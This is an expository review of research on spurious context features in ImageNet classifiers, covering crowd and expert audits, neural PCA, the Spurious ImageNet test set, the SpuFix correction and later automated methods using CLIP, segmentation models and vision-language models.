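The gap can shrink because accuracy rises on low-ranked pictures or because it falls on high-ranked ones. The ten highest-ranked pictures are a fifth of a class's validation set, so if accuracy fell by 15 points on them and stayed the same on the rest, the gap would shrink by 15 points and the class's accuracy would fall by 3. The gap and overall accuracy aren't enough to tell whether a network has learned to recognize otters on land or has become worse at recognizing them in water.

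The method also works better for some classes than others. For car wheel, networks already classify the low-ranked pictures well, so more training on them is unlikely to help with the other pictures.

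## A second audit by experts, tested on images of context alone

Several ImageNet classifiers label photographs of a bird feeder "hummingbird" even when there is no bird in them. Neuhaus and colleagues, the Tübingen group, searched all 1,000 classes for cues like the feeder. The crowd workers in the Maryland audits had judged whether a pattern belongs to the object. Neuhaus and colleagues instead tested whether the pattern alone makes a classifier predict the class, using real photographs that show the cue without the object.

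### Harmful spurious features

A cue, such as a bird feeder, is *correlated* with a class if it often appears with objects of that class but also appears without them. It becomes *spurious* when a classifier uses it as evidence for the class. A spurious cue is *harmful* if it alone is enough for the classifier to predict the class.

Neuhaus and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In a **spurious class extension**, the classifier predicts the class for pictures that contain only the cue, as with the lone bird feeder. This hardly lowers accuracy on ImageNet's test pictures, because few of them show a feeder without a hummingbird. With a **spurious shared feature**, the cue appears in two classes but more often in one. For example, both fireboats and fountains produce water jets, but the jets are more common in the fireboat pictures, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.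 This does lower test accuracy.

One cue can cause both problems. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers are also common in pictures of bees. When bees sit on a feeder, classifiers still label the image "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees. This error is stronger evidence of a fault than the same label on an empty feeder. ImageNet-1k has no class for bird feeders, so none of the 1,000 labels a classifier must choose from is correct for an empty one, and "hummingbird" is not a bad guess.

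### Neural PCA

Neuhaus and colleagues examined combinations of units, rather than single units as the Maryland group had. They found these combinations with *class-wise neural PCA*, which applies principal component analysis (PCA) to one class at a time. PCA is a standard way to find the directions in which data varies most.

They first multiply each unit's activation by its weight for the class, but don't add up the results:

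$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

This gives a list of 2,048 numbers, each the contribution of one unit to the class score. They average these lists over the training images of the class to get $\bar\psi_k$, then subtract it from each image's list. The result shows how the image differs from a typical image of its class.

PCA then finds the direction $v_1$ in which these differences vary most, the direction $v_2$ at a right angle to it in which they vary most after that, and so on. (The directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.) The contribution of component *l* to the class score is

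$$a_l(x) = s_l\, d_l(x)$$

Here $d_l(x) = v_l \cdot (\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k)$ measures how far the image lies from the class average in direction $v_l$. The factor $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$, which converts that distance into points of class score. Adding all the contributions to the class's average score gives back the original score:

$$f_k(x) = m_k + \sum_l a_l(x)$$

Here $m_k$ is the average score of the class's training images. It is a constant, so all differences in score between images come from the components.

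Suppose there are only two units, and an image's contributions are 2 and 1 points above the class average. Let the directions be $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$.

| Component | Distance along the direction | Sum of entries | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.08 |
| 2 | −0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.08 |

The contributions add up to 3, as they should. The second component has little effect on the score because its entries nearly cancel. An image would have to lie far out in that direction to change the prediction.

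### Why single units missed the bird feeder

The Maryland group ranked units by their average contribution to a class, while PCA detects variation around the average. The two methods therefore treat cues differently when they appear in only some of a class's pictures. Suppose a cue adds 2 points to the score in 15 percent of the pictures and nothing in the others. Its average contribution is 0.3, so it ranks below a pattern that adds 0.5 points to every picture. But the cue's variance is 0.51 and the pattern's is zero, so PCA detects only the cue.

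The bird feeder is such a cue. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder visible in 15 percent of the training pictures of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15 percent. They also computed the components for the Maryland group's own robust network, so that a difference between models couldn't explain the result. The top five units for hummingbird have very similar pictures and none captures the feeder, but one of the top five components does.

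PCA has the opposite weakness. It would miss a cue that every training picture contained to the same degree, because the cue would be part of the class average and no component would show it. Few cues are that constant, but the keys around a space bar may come close.

Overlap between units also wastes the annotators' time. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues counted how often two of the top five units had the same photograph among their five strongest. Five units form ten pairs, and each pair can share up to five photographs, so the highest possible count is 50. For single units, badger had the highest count, 28, and three of its units had the same five photographs. For neural PCA, the highest count was 10, for lumbermill.

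The class groom shows how such overlap can lead to inconsistent labels. Four of its top five units have nearly the same pictures and similar heatmaps, yet the crowd workers labeled three of them spurious and one core. Three of the votes were 3 to 2 and the other was 4 to 1. Since the pattern and the class were practically the same each time, at least one label must be wrong. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the majority vote. The components for groom are more varied, and three of them capture context: the bride, the ceiling and its lamps, and trees or bushes.

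However, components are not necessarily easier to interpret than units. PCA requires components to be at right angles to one another, but the network may not represent the cues in photographs that way. A cue can be spread over several components, as the feeder is, or share a component with other cues.

### Ten components in 45 seconds

For the full audit, Neuhaus and colleagues used a different robust ResNet-50, trained to withstand several kinds of small changes to an image. They took the 128 components with the largest variance in each class and generated a synthetic image for each by changing the pixels of a plain gray square. The changes increased the component's contribution as much as possible while keeping the image within a Euclidean distance of 30 from the gray square. The Maryland group's feature attacks started from a photograph and allowed a distance of up to 500.

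Starting from a gray image matters because a feature attack on a hummingbird photograph will usually still show a hummingbird. If a feeder emerges from a gray square without the bird, the component probably responds to the feeder alone. Neuhaus and colleagues then kept the ten components whose synthetic images the network assigned to the class most confidently. This selection favors harmful features, since a cue that can't produce a confident prediction by itself is unlikely to be among the ten.

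A machine learning researcher looked at each component's synthetic image, the five training pictures in which it contributes most, and heatmaps for all six. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if it met three conditions:

- The synthetic image mainly shows something that is not part of the object.
- The five training pictures consistently show the same thing.
- The heatmaps are mostly off the object.

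The first condition is the hardest to meet, and the crowd form had nothing like it.

The researcher took about 45 seconds per class, or 4.5 seconds per component, and finished in about 13 hours. At the earlier estimate of 45 seconds per feature, the crowd workers' 25,000 answers would have taken more than 300 hours.

The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. Because the second person reviewed only the components already marked, this step could remove mistakes but not recover missed cues. The researcher may well have missed some, since each component got only 4.5 seconds of review.

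### Comparing the two audits

| | Crowd audit | Expert audit |
|---|---|---|
| Examined per class | 5 units | 10 components |
| Needed for a "spurious" label | Majority of five workers | Agreement of two people |
| Labeled spurious | 630 (12.6%) | 322 (3.2%) |
| Classes with at least one | 357 | 233 |

The experts looked only for harmful features, so they would have passed over a cue that supports a prediction but can't produce one alone. Their lower count therefore doesn't mean that the crowd exaggerated. The groups also used different networks, and the experts examined twice as many candidates per class, though that should have raised their count.

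Greater strictness among the experts can't fully explain the difference between the two lists, because many of the experts' classes are missing from the crowd's list. Neuhaus and colleagues later built a test set for 100 of their classes and counted 46 for which the crowd audit had reported no spurious feature (the correct number is at most 44, as explained earlier). About 56 of the 100 classes are therefore on both lists, compared with the 36 expected if the audits were unrelated. The two methods agree more than they would by chance, but each also finds classes that the other misses.

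More classes therefore have a known spurious feature than either list includes. If the crowd audit missed the same share of the other 133 expert classes, the two lists together cover about 460 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This estimate is rough because the 100 classes aren't a random sample. The two lists may also include the same class for different cues.

### Spurious ImageNet

To test whether cues such as a feeder matter in real photographs as well as synthetic images, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by how much a given component contributes to the class score. They then searched the top of each list for photographs that contain the cue but not the object.

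In a first search, the researchers took the 625 top photographs that their robust network assigned to a class. They kept the ones that did not show the object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. The number left ranged from 77 (12 percent) for hummingbird to 179 (29 percent) for freight car. Some of the discarded photographs do show the object, so these percentages understate how often the ordinary classifiers share the robust network's mistakes.

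The test set, *Spurious ImageNet*, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 features, with one feature per class. Its selection rule is looser. Two people had to agree that each photograph shows the feature and not the class object, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class. The four classifiers are the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B.

To score a classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues compare the probability it gives the class on these 75 photographs with the probability on the 50 validation pictures that do show the object. They use the *AUC*, or area under the curve. Leaving ties aside, it is

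$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{50\cdot 75}\sum_{x}\sum_{z}\mathbf{1}\left[p_k(x) > p_k(z)\right]$$

where *x* runs over the pictures of the object, *z* over the pictures of context alone, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of the object gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen picture without it. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

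The robust network averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes. It scored 0.246 for band aid, so it ranked a picture with no band aid above a picture of one about three times out of four. The Maryland group's robust network scored 0.651.

Ordinary classifiers did better, especially if they had seen ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset with about 21,000 classes.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet-1k | Trained on 21k, then on 1k | Trained on 21k |
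|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network that has to tell "flag" from "flagpole" can't use the flag alone to recognize the pole. The network keeps most but not all of this benefit when it is then trained on the 1,000 ordinary classes. Neuhaus and colleagues describe this loss as general, but two Swin transformers in their results improved, from 0.808 and 0.820 with the larger set of classes to 0.877 and 0.898 after further training on the smaller one.

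Part of the advantage in the last column may come from the longer list of answers. When "flag" is available, it can take probability away from "flagpole" on a picture of a flag, even if the network's internal features haven't changed.

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set, since every network trained only on ImageNet-1k has them. As with the spuriosity rankings, the training set explains why the networks share the problem better than it explains why some have it worse. A ResNet-50 scored 0.851 and a ResNet-101 only 0.748, although both were trained on ImageNet-1k and the ResNet-101 is more accurate. That gap is almost as large as the improvement ConvNeXt-L got from ImageNet-21k.

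### What the selection does to the scores

Spurious ImageNet measures how a classifier handles difficult pictures of context, since every photograph in it had already misled at least two classifiers. Neuhaus and colleagues left out the feeders that most of their classifiers got right, so the test can't show how often a classifier mistakes a feeder for a hummingbird.

The choice of classifiers used to select the pictures could also favor some networks over others, because a network should do badly on a test built from its own mistakes. But ConvNeXt-B, which was used to select the pictures, scored 0.802, practically the same as the larger ConvNeXt-L, which wasn't. The two may make the same mistakes, in which case the test is unfair to both.

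The four networks used to select the images are all convolutional, so the test may be a little easier for transformers. Among ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, the five transformers averaged 0.86 and the 18 convolutional networks 0.82. The selection could account for some or all of this difference, which supports the caution of Neuhaus and colleagues, who see no clear advantage for transformers. Their results also don't fit the claim from the noise tests that transformers rely *more* on context.

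A small check without this selection supports the main finding. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten pictures each of bird feeders, buildings by canals and American flags, without looking at any network's predictions or component values. Their robust network labeled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". It mislabeled 21 of the 30 pictures, but the check covered only one weak network and three cues already known to be strong.

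*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) gives a broader estimate. Many classifiers, including ResNet-50, average a grid of features before the last layer. Because that layer only multiplies and adds, it can also be applied to each cell of the grid separately, which gives every cell its own prediction. Karjauv covered the boxes around the objects in ImageNet's validation pictures and checked whether any cell in the remaining background still produced the right class. This happened in 24.6 percent of the pictures for an EfficientNet and 37.9 percent for MaxViT, which is partly a transformer. Three other networks fell between these two.

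These figures cover all 1,000 classes and don't depend on anyone's list of cues. But the test is lenient because only one cell in the grid has to be right, and the prediction for the full picture would be right less often. The shape of the covered area may also reveal something about the object.

### When a high score is misleading

The AUC measures only how a classifier ranks images relative to each other. A classifier that scores every feeder slightly lower than every hummingbird gets a perfect AUC, even if it labels all the feeders "hummingbird".

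Something similar happens with quills, where the cue is handwriting. A ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k training has an AUC of 0.93 for this class, but it labels 71 or 76 percent of the pictures without a quill as "quill" (Neuhaus and colleagues give both figures). The AUC shows only how well the classifier separates pictures with a quill from those without, so someone who wants to know how often it will be wrong needs the percentage of mislabeled pictures.

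Low scores can also have more than one cause. For hockey puck, the AUC is 0.69, and the classifier labels all 75 pictures without a puck as "puck". In the validation pictures, the puck is tiny or missing, and the players and the edge of the rink fill the frame. The two sets are so similar that even a good classifier would have trouble separating them. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like.

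### SpuFix

Because the class score is a sum of component contributions, removing a spurious one is simple. SpuFix subtracts it whenever it is positive:

$$\text{new score} = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\ \text{spurious}} \max\big(0,\, a_l(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only the spurious components for class *k*. If the feeder component adds 3 points to the hummingbird score, SpuFix subtracts them, but if the component lowers the score, SpuFix makes no correction for it. The method needs no retraining and no labels beyond those from the audit.

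On the robust network, it raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. AUC improved for 95 of the 100 classes, and rose from 0.246 to 0.778 for band aid. Some of the drop in accuracy may not mean that the network got worse at recognizing objects. In classes such as puck and balance beam, cropping often removes the object from the test image, and the network had been right only because of the context.

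Other networks have different units, so the components don't apply to them directly. For each network, Neuhaus and colleagues instead found the direction in its weighted features that correlates most closely with the robust network's component across the class's training images, and cut that direction's positive contribution. The gains were smaller, probably because the match is imperfect. ConvNeXt-L improved from 0.803 to 0.819, and the version with ImageNet-21k training improved from 0.910 to 0.913. VOLO-D5, a transformer trained only on ImageNet-1k, improved from 0.882 to 0.907. Accuracy hardly changed.

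These results are somewhat circular, because SpuFix cuts the same component values that were used to select the test photographs. The 30 independently collected pictures again provide a check. On these, SpuFix reduced the robust network's mistakes from six to three for feeders, from eight to four for canal scenes and from seven to none for flags.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows that a much smaller intervention can work nearly as well as SpuFix. The method uses sparse autoencoders to find features at every layer of a transformer, then traces which of them lead to a prediction. For a freight car, the last layer combines features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers examined one picture for each of seven classes, picked out the spurious feature and switched it off. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for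 SpuFix, which uses all the training pictures of a class. These seven classes seem unusually easy to repair, since SpuFix improved the ViT-B networks in the Tübingen study by less than 0.01 across all 100 classes.

### Later tests of context alone

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, tested several sizes of CLIP on 50 of the Tübingen cues and on others they had found themselves. They compared matching CLIP's image features with the name of the class, as CLIP normally does, with passing the same features to a linear classifier trained on images. The version that used names was better at telling the object from its context, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

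Since the image features were the same, the difference must come from the final step. This supports the view that a classifier picks up many of these cues when it learns from ImageNet's labels. The comparison favors CLIP somewhat, because the 50 cues come from a network trained on those labels. But matching by name did much worse than the linear classifier with ambiguous names such as "crane" and with pictures that contain writing.

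Other researchers have generated pictures of context instead of searching for them. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) describes an image generator tuned to produce spurious cues. In every class tested except flagpole, its pictures misled four classifiers more often than those in Spurious ImageNet did. Tests on generated pictures can show how badly a classifier may fail, but not how often it will be given such pictures.

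Researchers can also use generated pictures to test combinations of cues. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports AUC scores for the class ox on generated scenes without an ox. Two networks scored below 0.9 when the scene combined several cues, such as an Indian person pulling a cart across a savanna.

*DiG-IN* (2023) uses a generator to edit real training pictures, raising or lowering a component that Neuhaus and colleagues had labeled spurious. The water around a shark or the flowers around a butterfly change while the animal stays largely the same, and the classifier's confidence in the class changes considerably. This is closer to a true counterfactual than comparing two different photographs, because the animal's pose and size hardly vary.

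Two further projects extend the search to models that answer questions about pictures. *SpurLens* (2025) applies the cue-by-cue rankings of Hosseini and colleagues to the same 100 classes, with newly suggested cues. The largest gap in recognition between pictures with and without a cue varies widely by class. Llama 3.2 recognized the American alligator 24.7 percentage points more often in pictures with lily pads. For indigo bunting, a bird that the Tübingen audit had linked to twigs, no model's gap exceeded 6.7 points. Both results can hold, since a model can recognize the bird without twigs and still mislabel a picture of twigs alone as the bird.

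*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested for that second kind of mistake by searching automatically for real photographs in which a model reports an object that isn't there. With three models and 380 kinds of objects, the search found about 950,000 such photographs, in more than 19,000 groups of similar pictures. Training one of the models, PaliGemma, on the photographs that had misled it reduced these mistakes.

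## Replacing the crowd with automatic labelers

Both audits needed people to look at every candidate feature, if only for a few seconds. Wang and colleagues describe two ways to replace these people but test neither. The first finds the object in the picture and checks whether the feature's heatmap falls on it. The second starts from a written list of cues and doesn't use the robust network.

### Comparing the heatmap with the object

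An open-vocabulary segmentation model outlines whatever a user names. Given the word "otter", it marks the pixels that belong to the otter. An automatic labeler can then compare this outline with the feature's activation map. The share of the map that lies on the object is

$$q = \frac{\sum_p M_p\,O_p}{\sum_p M_p}$$

where $M_p$ is the value of the map at pixel *p*, and $O_p$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. If *q* is below one half in the pictures that activate the feature most, the labeler calls the feature spurious.

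This should work for the water around an otter, but it will fail for thin objects. If a balance beam is 10 pixels high in the image and each block of the activation map is 32 pixels high, the beam fills less than a third of any block it crosses. The labeler would then call a unit spurious even if the unit responded only to the beam.

The labeler would make the opposite mistake with graffiti on a freight car. The graffiti lies entirely within the car's outline, so the labeler would call it core, although it isn't part of what makes something a freight car. Places are also a problem, because a segmentation model has no clear object to outline for "lakeside" or "promontory", just as the crowd workers had no clear object to judge.

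### Sorting pictures by written cues

The second method uses a vision-language model such as CLIP. Someone lists cues that might accompany a class, such as "water" for otters. CLIP scores every otter picture for its similarity to each phrase, which gives one ranking per cue. The auditor compares the studied classifier's accuracy on the highest- and lowest-ranked pictures for each cue and drops the cues that make no difference. Adding a cue takes almost no effort, and each accuracy gap is already linked to a named cue.

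But the list contains only what someone thought to write down, and few people would think of fingers for band aids.

A gap also doesn't prove that a cue is spurious. Sorting images by "whiskers" could produce a gap because an otter is harder to recognize with its face hidden, so someone still has to keep parts of the object off the list.

Long lists of cues also produce false alarms. In the earlier example, with ten pictures at each end, chance alone gives the gap for one class a standard deviation of 18 points. With that much noise, the largest of 32 unrelated gaps would average about 37 points even if none of the cues mattered.

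### The case for keeping a person

Wang and colleagues prefer to keep a person involved. That person can look at the features to see which cues a model is likely to use, and decide which ones it should ignore. A segmentation model can show that a flame lies outside the matchstick, but whether a classifier should use the flame depends on what the classifier is for.

Labeling by hand is also a modest amount of work. Wang and colleagues estimate that a person with a suitable interface needs 30 to 40 seconds per class, or 8 to 11 hours for all of ImageNet, which is close to the 13 hours that the Tübingen expert took. Automatic labeling would therefore save little time on a single audit of this size, but much more for someone with many datasets or thousands of features per class.

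The argument about choice applies better to an engineer inspecting their own classifier than to the crowd audit. The crowd workers only judged whether a pattern belonged to an object. The researchers had decided when they wrote the form which cues a classifier should ignore.

### Generated pictures compared with the crowd's labels

In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) built a method similar to the first and compared its labels with the crowd's. They used generated pictures instead of heatmaps. For each feature, they adjusted the input of an image generator until its pictures strongly activated the feature and made the robust network predict the class. They generated ten such pictures, and a segmentation model marked the pixels showing the named object. If the object filled more than a set share of the pictures on average, the feature counted as core, and otherwise as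 spurious.

The test covered 90 classes, 15 for each number of spurious features from zero to five. In animate classes where the crowd gave all five features the same label, the two methods agreed more than 80 percent of the time. In classes with both core and spurious features, they agreed only about 50 percent of the time.

That is no better than guessing. Exactly half of the features in the mixed classes are spurious, so a labeler that always answered "core" would do as well. The method can apparently tell whether the network recognizes a class by context or by the object, but not which features within a class are core and which are spurious. One reason may be that every picture also has to trigger the class, which could make the pictures for its five features more alike.

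Even 80 percent agreement would not be enough for all of ImageNet, where only one feature in eight is spurious. If we take the crowd's labels as correct, a labeler that was right 80 percent of the time on both core and spurious features would find 504 of the 630 spurious features but also flag 874 core ones, so nearly two thirds of the features it flagged would be core.

Pennisi and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the crowd's labels, arguing that heatmaps and feature attacks can mislead workers. They asked 100 graduate students how closely explanatory images resembled the highlighted part of a photograph. On a 1-to-5 scale, the generated pictures averaged 3.08 and feature attacks averaged 2.40. But the crowd workers seldom mentioned the feature attacks, and the generated pictures' higher score doesn't show that any particular label is wrong. Having new people judge the disputed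 features would have been a better test.

In at least one case, the generated pictures support the crowd. Workers labeled unit 389 spurious for Alpine ibex by three votes to two. The pictures generated for the same unit and the class marmot show rocks, so the majority was probably right.

### CLIP as the judge

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses neither the robust network nor human labelers. It trains a sparse autoencoder on a CLIP vision transformer and uses the autoencoder's features as the candidate cues. GPT-4o writes a short description of each feature, but the descriptions are not used for labeling.

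To label a feature *c* for a class, they blank out the region where it is active, and separately blank out everything else. They then measure CLIP's similarity *P* between each version of the picture and the class name:

$$N = \mathrm{avg}\,\frac{P(\text{whole picture})}{P(\text{without } c)}, \qquad S = \mathrm{avg}\,\frac{P(\text{only } c)}{P(\text{whole picture})}, \qquad A = \frac{N+S}{2}$$

*N* measures how necessary the feature is, and *S* how sufficient. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for a full picture of a sea turtle, 0.20 with the shell removed and 0.27 with only the shell. Then *N* is 1.5, *S* is 0.9 and *A* is 1.2. Features whose *A* is far enough above the class average count as "target", which roughly corresponds to core. The rest are "context", and those unusually active in the class also count as "bias". Choi and Lim's main example is the beach, which appears in about 75 percent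 of ImageNet's leatherback turtle pictures.

The weakness is that CLIP itself relies on context. If it has learned to associate leatherbacks with beaches, the similarity will stay high when only the beach is left and fall when the beach is removed. Both effects raise *A*, so the more CLIP depends on a cue, the more likely the method is to label it part of the target. This is a realistic concern because one CLIP model did much worse on black swans away from water.

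On six datasets with human annotations, the features detected objects, textures, backgrounds and other attributes better than captions from two vision-language models did. This shows that the features are good at finding cues, but deciding whether a cue belongs to the object is a separate task.

### Cue lists written by a language model

*SpurLens* follows the second method, but GPT-4 writes the list and an object detector ranks the pictures. GPT-4 also takes over the crowd's task by answering a series of text-only questions about whether each cue is part of the object.

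A person had to choose the worked examples in the prompts. One treats soil as part of a plant pot, whereas the crowd had labeled food spurious for plate. Another treats trains and railroads as inseparable, which removes railroads from the list of cues for trains. Removing them is reasonable because a ranking can't test a cue that nearly every picture contains. But this approach also excludes some of the strongest context, probably including the other keys around a space bar.

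The Maryland team had people check the detector on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked pictures for 45 classes. They agreed with it about whether the cue was present 92.5 percent of the time on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and 89.4 percent of the time on ImageNet. For 20 object-cue pairs, the team also recalculated the accuracy gaps from human labels, and the new gaps had a correlation of 0.988 with the originals. The detector is therefore reliable enough for this purpose, but neither check could reveal a cue that GPT-4 had left out.

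Another comparison suggests the lists are incomplete. Only about half of the cues that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 proposed for the Hard ImageNet classes had a near-equivalent on GPT-4's list, and about a third weren't closely related to anything on it. For howler monkey, only GPT-4 suggested bananas and only Qwen suggested ferns. The team considers the overlap substantial and says it aims for precision, not completeness.

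The next table shows results for the 100 classes in Neuhaus and colleagues' test set. For each class and model, the team kept the cue with the largest effect, which again exaggerates the differences. The last two columns show how often the model reported an object in pictures from other classes.

| Model | Object recognized, with cue | Object recognized, without cue | Object reported in other classes, with cue | Object reported in other classes, without cue |
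|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The cue made these reports about ten times as common for Qwen3.5 and at least 18 times as common for the others. Some of the reports may still be correct. The pictures come from other ImageNet classes, but 14 percent of ImageNet's validation pictures contain several objects, according to Wang and colleagues. A picture labeled "palace" that shows a flag may well show a flagpole. The models tested are small or older, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current ones.

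Naming the strongest cue in the prompt and warning that it wasn't proof of the object hardly helped models recognize objects. The accuracy gap on Hard ImageNet fell from 10.4 to 9.6 points for Llama-3.2 but rose from 6.2 to 8.1 points for Qwen2-VL.

### What a written list misses

DASH searches for photographs in which a model reports an absent object. To measure how much a written list of misleading scenes leaves out, Augustin and colleagues ran this search in two ways. In the first, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of such scenes for each object, and the researchers looked for real photographs that matched. In the second, they started from the same descriptions but used an image generator to adjust a picture until the model under test reported the object and an object detector did not. They then looked for real photographs similar to the generated pictures.

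Across three models, the written descriptions led to about 340,000 misleading photographs in 7,525 groups, while the adjusted pictures led to about 607,000 in 11,756 groups. For the word "dam", the descriptions turned up waterfalls and other water, as expected. The adjusted pictures also turned up things that people would be unlikely to list, such as cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet. In another unlikely case, a different model identified photographs of beads as leopards.

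DASH also automates an easier judgment than the crowd's. It only has to decide whether the object is in the picture, not whether a pattern is part of the object. People checked 3,800 of the photographs and found that 5.2 percent contained the object after all and another 7.8 percent were ambiguous.

To keep those numbers low, the researchers discarded every photograph in which the detector detected even a faint sign of the object. The search can therefore miss mistakes that the detector and the model both make. For example, if both mistake a bird feeder for a hummingbird, the search leaves out the feeder pictures.

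Photographs that misled one model often misled others too, though the rate varied from 60 percent for a model built on CLIP to 11 percent for Llama-3.2. Size made little difference for Qwen2-VL, whose 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions had rates of 19 and 18 percent.

### Could a current model fill in the crowd's form?

None of these systems asks a multimodal model to complete the same form as the crowd workers. To do so, the model would have to determine whether a red area is on the ibex or on the mountain behind it, and recent tests suggest that models are still weak at such judgments.

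In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had answered incorrectly, so they are harder for models than a random sample would be. Current models also show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

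Suppose a model filled in the form correctly 97 percent of the time for both kinds of features. It would find 611 of the 630 spurious features and wrongly flag 131 core ones, so about 18 percent of the features it flagged as spurious would be core. Under the simple voting model used earlier, that share is between 6 and 42 percent for the crowd if individual workers err 10 to 20 percent of the time. A current model could therefore be about as reliable as the crowd, but nobody knows the true error rate of either on this task.

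Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer would help only if its mistakes vary. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that many do. The five best models averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on closely related versions of a question, but scored 100 percent when one correct answer was enough.

The crowd's votes are public, so anyone could run the comparison on all 5,000 pairs. Disagreements with unanimous votes would mostly point to errors by the model. On close votes, such as the one on the Alpine ibex, the workers could just as easily be wrong.
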